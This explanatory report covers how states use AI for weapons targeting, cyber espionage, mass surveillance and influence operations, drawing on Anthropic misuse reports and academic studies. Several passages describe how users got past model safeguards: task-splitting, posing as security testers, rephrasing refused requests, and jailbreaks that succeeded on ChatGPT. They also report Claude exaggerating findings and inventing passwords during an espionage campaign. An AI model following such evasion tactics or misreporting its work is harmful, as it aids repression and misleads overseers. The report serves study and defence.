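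A country that fears a first strike might try to guarantee retaliation by automating it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes this option, whose best-known example is the Soviet system Dead Hand. In 2019 two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, suggested that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. If such a system worked and the country's rivals believed it did, it would make a first strike less attractive, but it could start a war by mistake.

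AI could reduce that danger by making early warning more accurate, but only if officials knew when to doubt the AI's output. The Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop Again* links bias in the use of such tools to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

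### What AI models can do for targeting and drones

Autonomous weapons would have to be very numerous to be destructive enough for Type-2a, as nuclear weapons already are. Finding targets and writing the software to hit them have traditionally required scarce experts, which limited how many such weapons a state could use well. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports how well AI models did both tasks in new tests.

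In one test, Anthropic used AI to invent social media records for protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Models had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and which people mattered to an investigation. A typical set of records ran to 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on average to complete an assessment. The invented posts were repetitive and somewhat unnatural, so Anthropic uses the results to compare models and does not claim that the models would do as well on real people.

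In another test, models had to work out where 6,000 real photographs were taken. No humans tried the same photographs, so Anthropic compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess the location of a street scene. Players in the top 0.01% had a median error of 151 km, against 37 km for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the players could look around and move through the scene, while the models saw a single still image. The photographs were also more varied than the game's street scenes.

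Models also tried to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts in a public 2010 dataset. The median errors of 20 to 31 km were far smaller than the 727 km from always guessing New York, but still too large to find a house. At least one model reliably placed 8% of the users within a kilometre of home. Most of these users had mentioned something specific, such as a street or a student hall. Anthropic found no sign that the models had memorized the dataset.

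In the weapons tests, each model wrote flight software for a simulated drone and could revise it after a limited number of test flights. The table compares four of Anthropic's Claude models with Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in locating a photograph | 181 km | 37 km | 47 km | 385 km | 384 km |
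| Median error in locating a home from posts | 22 km | 20 km | 21 km | 26 km | 31 km |
| Hits on a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hits on vehicles across all nine difficulty settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Flights dropping payloads within 5 m of a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. When interference cut off satellite navigation near the destination, Opus 5 still got within five metres of it on about a third of its flights, but Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 metres away. Every model did badly when a false navigation signal drifted slowly off course.

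Anthropic thinks these results are a lower bound on what the models can do, because they worked without internet access or a human engineer to correct their mistakes. But the drones flew only in simulation, with simpler images than a real camera would record. No human engineers attempted the same flights, so the results don't show whether the models are better or worse than the people they might replace. The tests also did not cover finding someone on a battlefield in near-real time, or measure how much a model would help a weapons programme.

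For a state at war, the models' failures may matter less than they seem, because armies already have working software for much of this. Anthropic notes that on current Ukrainian attack drones, a human operator picks the target and the drone's own vision system flies the last few hundred metres. A state that already builds such drones would gain no new ability from the model that scored 80% against a parked car, but the model might let it use fewer engineers to adapt its software when the enemy changed its defences.

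Weapons that can attack autonomously predate current AI models. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces fighting in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating this way. Fox News reported that the US military has since confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran. That phrase could cover anything from sorting intelligence to recommending targets, so it is weak evidence that any attack was made without a human choosing the target.

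Small drones are also a very inefficient way to reach Bostrom's threshold, since a state would need 1.2 billion of them if each killed one person. A more plausible danger is that drones could help destroy a rival's nuclear forces. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that autonomous weapons could attack command posts and nuclear weapons too quickly for the other side to respond. Cheap drones might also make wars between nuclear powers more likely, because a leader who expects few casualties among his own soldiers has less to lose by attacking. If such a war went badly, either side could still use its nuclear weapons.

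### What weapons programmes gained

Tests of models can't show who uses the models or what those users gain. In September 2026 Anthropic described six cases in which people had used Claude for weapons-related work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the four cases that involved developing weapons, the users already had expertise in the hardware and access to it.

The group in northern Yemen comes closest to having gained a new ability, since it used Claude for work that a state with its own missile industry would have had human engineers to do. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. It gave several copies of Claude different jobs. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help explain what had gone wrong.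 Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

Russian freelancers designed a drone swarm to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They trained its vision system on combat footage from Ukraine. They claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and other Russian state bodies, but Anthropic couldn't confirm the claim and does not consider them a state entity. If the Russian state did fund them, it was buying cheap engineering from outside its own arms industry.

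The Chinese cases better illustrate how AI helps a state that already had experts. One user, whom Anthropic thinks worked with a defence manufacturer, drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude criticize each draft as a hostile reviewer would. Another, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions, built about 16 software modules to plan how to jam radars and suppress air defences. Partway through, the default scenario changed to 12 targets, including air bases, missile batteries and a command bunker in Taiwan.

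The Taiwan software might increase Chinese leaders' incentive to attack if it persuaded them that an attack would harm China less than they had thought. But armed forces plan for wars they never fight, and a simulation is no more reliable than its assumptions about the enemy. Anthropic learned what the developer was working on but not whether any commander believed the results. The remaining two cases involved buying restricted goods for Russian customers and collecting public information on foreign directed-energy weapons. In both, AI mainly reduced the amount of office work.

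Anthropic separately describes an Iran-linked user who compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces. The user combined public ship and aircraft identifiers, satellite imagery queries and names from the captions of military photographs. The approach was useful because much of the information was already online. It would reveal little about missile submarines on patrol, which don't broadcast their positions.

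### Covert biological and chemical programmes

A state that wants to develop a biological weapon in secret needs scientists, and each one might reveal the secret. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. AI could reduce the number of people such a programme needs, which would lower the risk of exposure. That would make secret programmes more tempting even if AI contributed no new science.

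Anthropic's five biological cases from 2026 are weak evidence that state weapons programmes use AI, because the company could not determine what the researchers intended. One case was a grant application for research at a military institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can also help develop vaccines. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus into a weapon (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026).

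Anthropic's safeguards blocked the chikungunya requests. The platform the researchers used then began sending sensitive questions to other companies' models. In another case, a scientist planned research on how highly lethal bird flu adapts to mammals, but the safeguards left only Anthropic's weakest models available. Anthropic judged that these models had mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design.

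The other cases were similarly ambiguous. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins, which can be used as medicines or weapons. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions in official progress reports vague. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

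Foreign AI models are also risky for a secret programme to use. The researcher who wanted vague progress reports revealed more to Claude, and so to Anthropic, than to the reports' readers. A careful government would run a model on its own computers, so the cases an American company can see probably exclude the best-hidden work. This makes it hard to judge how much AI has helped states.

Toxins do not spread from person to person, so they could hardly reach Bostrom's threshold, but a modified influenza virus might. An ordinary leader would have little reason to release a pathogen that could spread back and kill his own people, unless he believed he could protect them, perhaps with a vaccine. Lowering the cost of making such a pathogen would not remove this reason for restraint.

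A state biological programme is more likely to fit Type-2a through an accident. A government might study a dangerous virus because it fears that its rivals are doing so, and accept the chance of a leak because much of the harm would fall on other countries. If AI lets more laboratories do this research, the total risk rises even if nobody deliberately uses a biological weapon. A similar incentive could lead AI companies to release unsafe systems.

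### Cyber operations

States already spy on one another constantly. The best-known case of AI doing much of the spying is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

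The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to a break-in or deciding which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

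Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, so it is a better measure of the AI's share of the activity than of its contribution to success. Choosing a target, for example, takes a few minutes but can matter more than thousands of automated requests. Anthropic could also see only what happened on Claude, so the human share would have been higher if the group's own experts did important work elsewhere.

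Claude was not very reliable at hacking. It exaggerated its findings, presented public information as important discoveries, and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work. Its claims therefore had to be checked. The operators mostly used standard open-source tools, and the novelty was in having AI coordinate them.

Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. They complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence for other defenders to check, and questioned how attackers had got so much more out of Claude than ordinary users could. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming both powerful and responsible, but that doesn't make its description false. By September 2026 it had described similar operations,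 which make the degree of automation more believable, though that evidence also comes mostly from Anthropic.

One of these later cases involved an operator whose activity matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The operator targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognized one of the operator's programs, AI agents automatically changed it until it escaped detection. The operator also broke into the email of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. The stolen technology may have been worth more to Russia than the labour that AI saved.

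Attackers used to lose time rebuilding their tools whenever defenders discovered them, but AI can now do much of that rebuilding. The Next Web describes the result as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". Russian intelligence had skilled hackers long before it had AI, so AI seems more likely to speed up its operations than to give it new abilities.

A Chinese-speaking group in Hunan may have gained more from AI. At least two of its members were undergraduates, yet Anthropic says the group's AI agents searched for software flaws around the clock. In one month, the agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment. The group attacked about 50 organizations and also collected foreign military publications that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. Anthropic doesn't claim the government directed it. If states can hire or tolerate many such groups, they could get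 many more unknown flaws without training more elite hackers.

None of this spying could devastate civilization by itself, but a cyberattack on the networks that carry nuclear launch orders might contribute to that, because it could stop a country from retaliating. Winter-Levy also mentions that AI might help a state break into the systems a rival uses to track and communicate with its own submarines. None of the state-linked operations that Anthropic described is known to have reached such systems. But a government that found an intruder in one might not be able to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing a first strike, and in a crisis it would have little time to find out.

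## AI-enabled surveillance and repression

The hackers in those cases mostly spied on foreign governments and companies. Governments also spy on their own citizens and on critics who have moved abroad. Secret police could always follow, bug and question any one person they were interested in, so AI adds fairly little there. Its larger effect is to increase the number of people a government can watch.

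### From a phone signal to a summons

Suppose a woman goes to a protest, and a security service wants to know who she is and what to do about her.

The service first needs data. A street camera films her face, her phone connects to a nearby mast, and a friend posts a photograph of the crowd. Many states already collect such data in bulk, which doesn't require a language model.

A face, a phone number and a username are not much use for surveillance until they are linked to one person. In many countries, a phone number can be traced through its SIM registration to an identity card. Usernames are harder to trace, but people leave clues. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how US federal agencies can legally buy commercial datasets and match them against social media. Someone who has logged in to a delivery service with an anonymous X account just once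 may have revealed their name and perhaps their home address.

The service then works out whom she knows and what she thinks. Ordinary software has been able to map contacts from call records for decades, but until recently a person had to read her messages to learn her opinions. Keyword searches helped, but a search for "protest" misses messages that call it "the picnic" and returns complaints about the traffic it caused.

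Officials next decide who is worth the trouble. They might rank people by a score, or pick out anyone who seems to organize others.

Then someone has to act, for example by summoning the woman for questioning, arresting her or visiting her parents. This still takes people, but a government doesn't have to do it often. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a 15-year-old Russian girl who got 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny", the name of the late opposition leader, on a bus stop. A pensioner got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings, after he was identified from surveillance footage. An officer watching a recording could have made either identification without AI. But anyone who hears of such cases learns that the state can identify people long after the event.

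Language models help most with linking records, judging opinions and choosing targets, because these steps used to require human readers. They also help programmers build the systems that collect the data.

### How much reading a model replaces

If a million people each write 40 messages a day, averaging ten words, they produce 400 million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words an hour, so reading each day's messages once takes about 26,700 hours. If each reader works 1,500 hours a year, a security service would need about 6,500 people for the reading alone. Relative to population, that is more than the entire full-time staff of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which in 1989 employed about 91,000 people for a population of 16.4 million, or about 5,500 per million.

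400 million words is about 530 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. If a small model costs one dollar per million tokens it reads and five dollars per million it writes, reading all of this and writing a 50-token note on each person would cost about 780 dollars a day, or under 300,000 dollars a year. The 6,500 readers would cost 65 million dollars a year even if the service paid them only 10,000 dollars each.

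Officers would still have to look at the people the model flagged. The table assumes that they spend five minutes on each.

| Who reads the messages | Human hours a day | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 26,700 | 6,500 |
| A model reads everything and flags 1% of people each day | 830 | 200 |
| A model reads everything and flags 0.1% of people each day | 83 | 20 |

All these inputs are assumptions, but the gap is so large that tripling the model's price would hardly matter. Once reading is cheap, the number of staff depends mainly on how many people the model flags.

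The comparison with 6,500 readers exaggerates the saving, because a service of that kind would have searched for keywords and read a sample rather than everything. The model mostly processes messages that nobody would have read before.

Encryption also limits which messages a security service can read. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the devices in the conversation can decrypt them, and tapping the network doesn't reveal the text. To read it, the service has to break into a phone, or get an informer or a fake account into the group.

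States that could get the data were often limited by their ability to analyse it. The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to "collect it all", but according to Ball, who worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks, the agency gathered more than it could analyse in real time. When Congress asked for successes, the NSA could show only that its programme had helped catch one donation of 8,500 dollars to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Better analysis might have found more plots, if there were more to find.

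### The cases Anthropic found

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. The company found the surveillance cases in the report between January and July. It banned the accounts in every case, but the bans did not always stop the surveillance.

| Who was probably behind it | What they used Claude for | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant to Mali's state intelligence service | Engineering a national interception platform | The service has deployed the platform, which runs without Claude |
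| A contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Profiling and recruiting people with access to Uyghur units in Syria's army | The contractor approached targets; Claude declined to help with covert interrogation |
| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | In regular use |
| A Chinese city police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau | Monitoring people who might protest or complain | Daily reports, and a manual for the bureau's staff |
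| A contractor for Chinese government clients (medium confidence) | Briefings that scored news and posts by political sensitivity | Daily, with little human work |
| Two units tied to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies (high confidence) | Surveillance software and analysis of opposition accounts | At least one tool was already in use |
| S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor | A platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Pilot stage |

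The Malian platform, Lakana 360, covers every step up to the choice of targets. It collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognize a speaker who has changed SIM cards, match people against the national biometric register, flag anyone who uses encryption and infer when people are meeting in secret. An officer can enter any phone number and get a file written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the platform doesn't require one before producing the file. The consultant needed Claude only to design and build the platform. The finished platform runs models on the service's own computers, so banning the consultant did not turn it off.

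The Chinese cases involve more office work. One operator at the religious affairs desk ran four streams of work at once and filled in templates with fields for each target's scandals and anything else that might give officials leverage. Anthropic says the desk once had many teams of analysts, and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. It does not say how many analysts there were or how good the investigations are, so it is hard to judge how much labor AI saves.

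AI also replaced language skills. The contractor who pursued Uyghurs in Syria did not know Arabic, so Claude wrote his messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, whether the deception was convincing. He looked for people who were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families, and noted who still had relatives in Xinjiang. That information would be useful for blackmail only if Chinese domestic security cooperated.

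In Iran, one of two units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but harvested people's identities from social networks. Both units fed a central system called Arman, which keeps a person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts in one file, along with a tab labelled "action".

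These operations were much smaller than the million-person example. If a tweet averages 25 words, one analyst could read all 155,216 in about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The Chinese briefings drew on 15 to 30 or more foreign articles a day, which one person could probably read in a couple of hours. AI seems to have saved these users more time in writing, translating and programming than in reading. The Malian platform differs because it gives officers access to a whole country's records.

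Claude refused openly repressive requests more reliably than requests for parts of a repressive system. It refused to do explicit profiling for the Iranian units, but wrote much of the software they asked for. It refused the Chinese police academy student's request for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. After the student rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens and suggested whom to question, whom to monitor and whom to stop from filing a complaint. Claude also refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but refused less often after the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

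These are notable cases, so they can't show how common such use is. Anthropic could see what users asked Claude to do, but usually not what their superiors did with the answers, and it does not claim that any particular file led to an arrest. Which countries appear in the report also depends partly on Anthropic's own position. It bars users in China and counts state surveillance there as misuse, while the American defence department was a customer whose requests it could not see.

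Other sources support parts of the account. A 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories had already described an S2T product much like the one Anthropic found. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) notes that OpenAI had earlier reported that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

### Dissidents abroad

Many of the Chinese and Iranian operations targeted people in other countries. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying, analysed these cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (October 2026). According to a summary by the anoni.net community, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), the researchers think AI has changed repression across borders in four ways. It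 replaces some of the linguists, analysts and engineers that a state used to need. It turns scattered public posts into files on people's networks, locations and weaknesses. It lets a few staff run repeated, partly automated reporting. Its results can also help a state coerce people, recruit informers or plan physical surveillance.

The evidence for the last change is the weakest. A Chinese state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, but Pundyk and colleagues note that Anthropic's report does not show that such research led to a physical attack. They add that the report covers only what one company could detect over a short period. They still value it because earlier warnings were mostly extrapolated from what the technology could do.

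Physical attacks on exiles were increasing well before most of these cases. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (2025) cites Freedom House's finding that 48 states physically targeted people in 103 countries between 2014 and 2024. AI may make such campaigns easier to run, but the increase began before security services had chatbots, so AI can't be the main reason for it.

Surveillance can also silence exiles without violence. In the Citizen Lab researchers' earlier interviews, people described fear and isolation, and some had censored themselves or given up campaigning. If the possibility of being watched is enough to cause this, cheaper surveillance could do harm even when the files it produces are of poor quality and nobody reads them.

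In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. He also says that some users moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them.

### What ChatGPT would help with

The users in Anthropic's report were often skilled and persistent. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, tested what an ordinary user could get from the public website. Between March and May 2026 they gave ChatGPT 110 prompts and read every answer themselves. The prompts fell into seven categories, including planning camera networks, finding individuals and writing surveillance code.

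Half the prompts were plain requests, such as one for the technical specifications of a hidden network of microphones in a flat. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of these 55 (60%). The other 55 were jailbreaks, which use invented settings or other tricks to get around a model's safeguards, and 40 of them worked (73%). Sometimes ChatGPT began with a refusal and then gave the instructions. When it complied, it seldom mentioned OpenAI's rules or suggested a way to do the task with more privacy.

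The plain prompts and the jailbreaks described different tasks, so the two rates don't show how much the tricks helped. The rates also don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain and Vincent developed the prompts by trying earlier versions on ChatGPT and keeping the strategies that worked. Well-known tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, often failed.

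Some of the help may have been harmless. The prompts included ordinary technical tasks, such as building face recognition for several cameras, which both airports and secret police might want. Most plain requests also asked for a single paragraph, and a paragraph on hidden microphones gives far less detail than someone would need to build a working network.

Refusing requests is a limited defence against AI-enabled surveillance. If a model refuses every request for face recognition code, it fails many legitimate customers. If it judges each request separately, a patient user can build a surveillance system by asking for one part at a time. Pundyk and colleagues suggest looking for combinations of requests instead. A user who monitors social media, locates people, infers their politics and profiles their weaknesses is probably doing something that no single task would reveal. This check can't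 help when a government runs the model itself.

### The companies that sell surveillance

A government that can't build its own surveillance system can buy most of it. Different companies sell access to phones, data about people, and software that combines the data.

Spyware gets around encryption by reading messages on the phone itself. The best-known example is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells only to governments for fighting serious crime and terrorism. *Silenced by Surveillance*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the use of Pegasus against Carine Kanimba, whose father, the Rwandan dissident Paul Rusesabagina, was in prison in Rwanda. Pegasus gave its operator complete access to her phone. It was probably active while she discussed her father's release with Belgium's foreign minister, so the operator may have learned what the Belgian government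 planned to do.

Government agencies could hack phones with Pegasus spyware without using a language model. A model becomes useful when an agency has hacked thousands of phones and has too few people to read what is on them.

In the United States, companies sell much data and analysis without hacking anyone. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), a recorded discussion between journalists, describes police departments that track number plates with cameras from the company Flock, and immigration officers who find people with software from Palantir. The reporter Sam Biddle says that capabilities people used to associate with spy agencies are now for sale. Jason Koebler of 404 Media, a technology news site, argues that buying them helps the government avoid warrants, because contractors do things that officials would need a warrant to do themselves. The Defense Intelligence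 Agency, for example, has bought location data, and police forces that use Clearview AI can search faces without having to collect them.

Authoritarian governments also buy surveillance tools from one another and from the West. Global Voices describes a market in which countries including China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and Venezuela exchange tools and methods. Chinese developers publish many of their language models openly, so a government can adapt one and run it on its own computers.

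Vendors make intent harder to establish. S2T's apparent customers wanted briefings in formal Arabic with opinion broken down by Gulf nationality, and whoever built the platform was preparing more than 255 fake accounts. A vendor that builds such a platform can hardly think it is selling ordinary market research. But a company that sells number-plate cameras to thousands of police departments may expect them to look for stolen cars while knowing that some officers will use the cameras for other purposes.

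### Whether surveillance keeps rulers in power

The best evidence on how AI surveillance affects politics predates security services' use of language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that local authorities in China bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. The study used almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database built from news reports.

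Testing whether the purchases reduced unrest was harder, since places that expect trouble may buy more cameras. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but can't be controlled by officials. In areas that had bought more face recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

The purchases also helped the companies, which produced about 49% more software in the two years after they won a government contract, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI may reinforce each other, because the government gets a tool of control and its spending pays for further innovation.

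The weather comparison makes this better evidence than a simple correlation, but areas that bought face recognition may have strengthened their policing in other ways too. GDELT also misses unreported protests, and an effective surveillance state might suppress the reports as well as the protests. The data also cannot show whether the cameras worked by catching organizers or by frightening everyone else.

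Better surveillance can also change how a government treats people who don't protest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2021) compared Chinese counties with and without an earlier digital surveillance programme. Local governments that had the programme arrested more activists and spent less on public services. Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population reasonably content, but one who can identify his opponents can arrest them and spend less on the rest of the population.

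*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import face recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It did not find the same pattern in imports from the United States. The imports also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions. They may not have caused the decline, because a government that is already becoming more repressive might both buy the technology and weaken its courts.

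Language models could have larger effects than face recognition because they can identify critics who never go to a protest. They could also have smaller effects, because a local official who receives thousands of automated reports a month might ignore more of them than before. No evidence comparable to the Chinese protest data supports either possibility.

### Policing and repression

Police and security services have good reasons to use much of the same technology. Detectives often search seized phones and computers for evidence, and a model can find the relevant conversation faster than they can. Face recognition can help identify a murder suspect or a missing child. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* quotes the heads of the CIA and MI6, who wrote in 2024 that their services used AI for work "from summarisation to ideation" and for finding important information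 in very large datasets. They said the services also used it to test whether their own operations would stay secret.

The benefits of AI surveillance are clearest when investigators already have a suspect or know of a crime. Searching a whole population for people who might commit a rare crime is much less accurate. Suppose 100 people in a million are planning violence, and a model flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 people who are planning violence and about 10,000 who aren't, so only about 1% of the people it flags are planning violence.

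The same model's warnings would be right much more often if it looked for critics of the government, because there are more of them. If 10% of the million people are critics, it flags 99,000 critics and 9,000 others, so about 92% of its warnings are right. False accusations waste a detective's time, but a dictator may mind them less because they can make everyone else more careful.

Errors add up when the population is large. Hussain and Vincent mention SKYNET, an NSA programme that used communications data from 55 million people to estimate who was linked to terrorism. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 550,000 innocent people would have come under suspicion. Errors also fall unequally. Hussain and Vincent cite a study in which commercial face analysis systems misclassified far more darker-skinned women than lighter-skinned men.

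Policing differs from repression most clearly in what the state is looking for. Burglary is a crime whoever commits it, while the Chinese student's list included people who might file a complaint. But a government can make criticism a crime, as in the Russian cases, so it also matters whether anyone independent of the government can stop the search or overturn the punishment.

Lakana 360 had almost none of the usual safeguards. It did not require a court order, which would have made officers justify each search to someone outside the service. It could also keep data indefinitely, whereas a time limit would have made it harder to search through years of someone's life after they became inconvenient. With both safeguards, the platform would still have been intrusive, but the service would have had more trouble using it against journalists and opposition politicians.

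These safeguards are weaker in democracies than many people assume. Privacy International, a British campaign group, tried in 2026 to find out how intelligence agencies use AI and what rules apply. It concluded that the agencies appear to use AI on vast quantities of public and private data, and can probably analyse opinion, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. The British government exempts the intelligence agencies from many of its rules for AI. Privacy International compares the new tools with the growth of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s, which gave spies access to enormous amounts of private communication.

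Because the agencies work in secret, the paper had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and public statements, so its evidence is better for what agencies could do than for what they have done. It does cite reports that US officials used AI in 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts under "Catch and Revoke", a programme to cancel visas. The students were in the country legally, and officials were examining what they had said.

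Cooperation between police forces can also help repressive governments. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* warns that these governments can get sensitive information about people abroad through counter-terrorism agreements, cybercrime treaties and Interpol, the international police organization. A democracy that shares a suspect's records may help catch a terrorist, but it may also help a dictator find out where a critic lives.

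A single system can serve both city management and surveillance, because data that helps an ambulance avoid a crowd would also help the police identify the people in it. On 16 September 2026, Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, announced an "AI City Brain" that would combine data from government departments in real time to improve city management and emergency response. A senior official later said that the government did not intend to use it to watch individuals, but HRIC points out that the plans include law enforcement tools.

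## AI in large influence operations

Surveillance helps a government find the people who disagree with it. An influence operation, meaning an organized and usually concealed effort to change what a population believes or does, is supposed to change how many people disagree, or whom they blame. Claims about these operations often run together four quantities:

- Output: how much content the operators produce.
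- Reach: how many people see it.
- Persuasion: how far it changes the minds of those who see it.
- Political effect: whether the changed minds alter an election, a law or a war.

An influence operation can reach a large audience with relatively little content. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people who at their height published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half items a week per person, yet the material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. Researchers still debate the operation's concrete impact.

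AI has mainly made it easier for influence operations to produce content in bulk. In one case Anthropic described in September 2026, a single operator in Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request stories from Claude in fixed batches. The operator got at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories to turn into videos. Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

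The political effect of an influence operation also depends on things its operators don't control, such as how close an election is. Suppose an operation talks to 20,000 voters and persuades 1% of them, or 200 people, to switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up. Each switch cuts the lead by two votes, so 200 switches would overturn a lead of 300. Overturning a lead of 100,000 would take just over 50,000 switches.

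### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026). In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A website then connected them at random to an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. They exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

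The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. In every group except the random members of the public, the four best persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Number | How far they shifted agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
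|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

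AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

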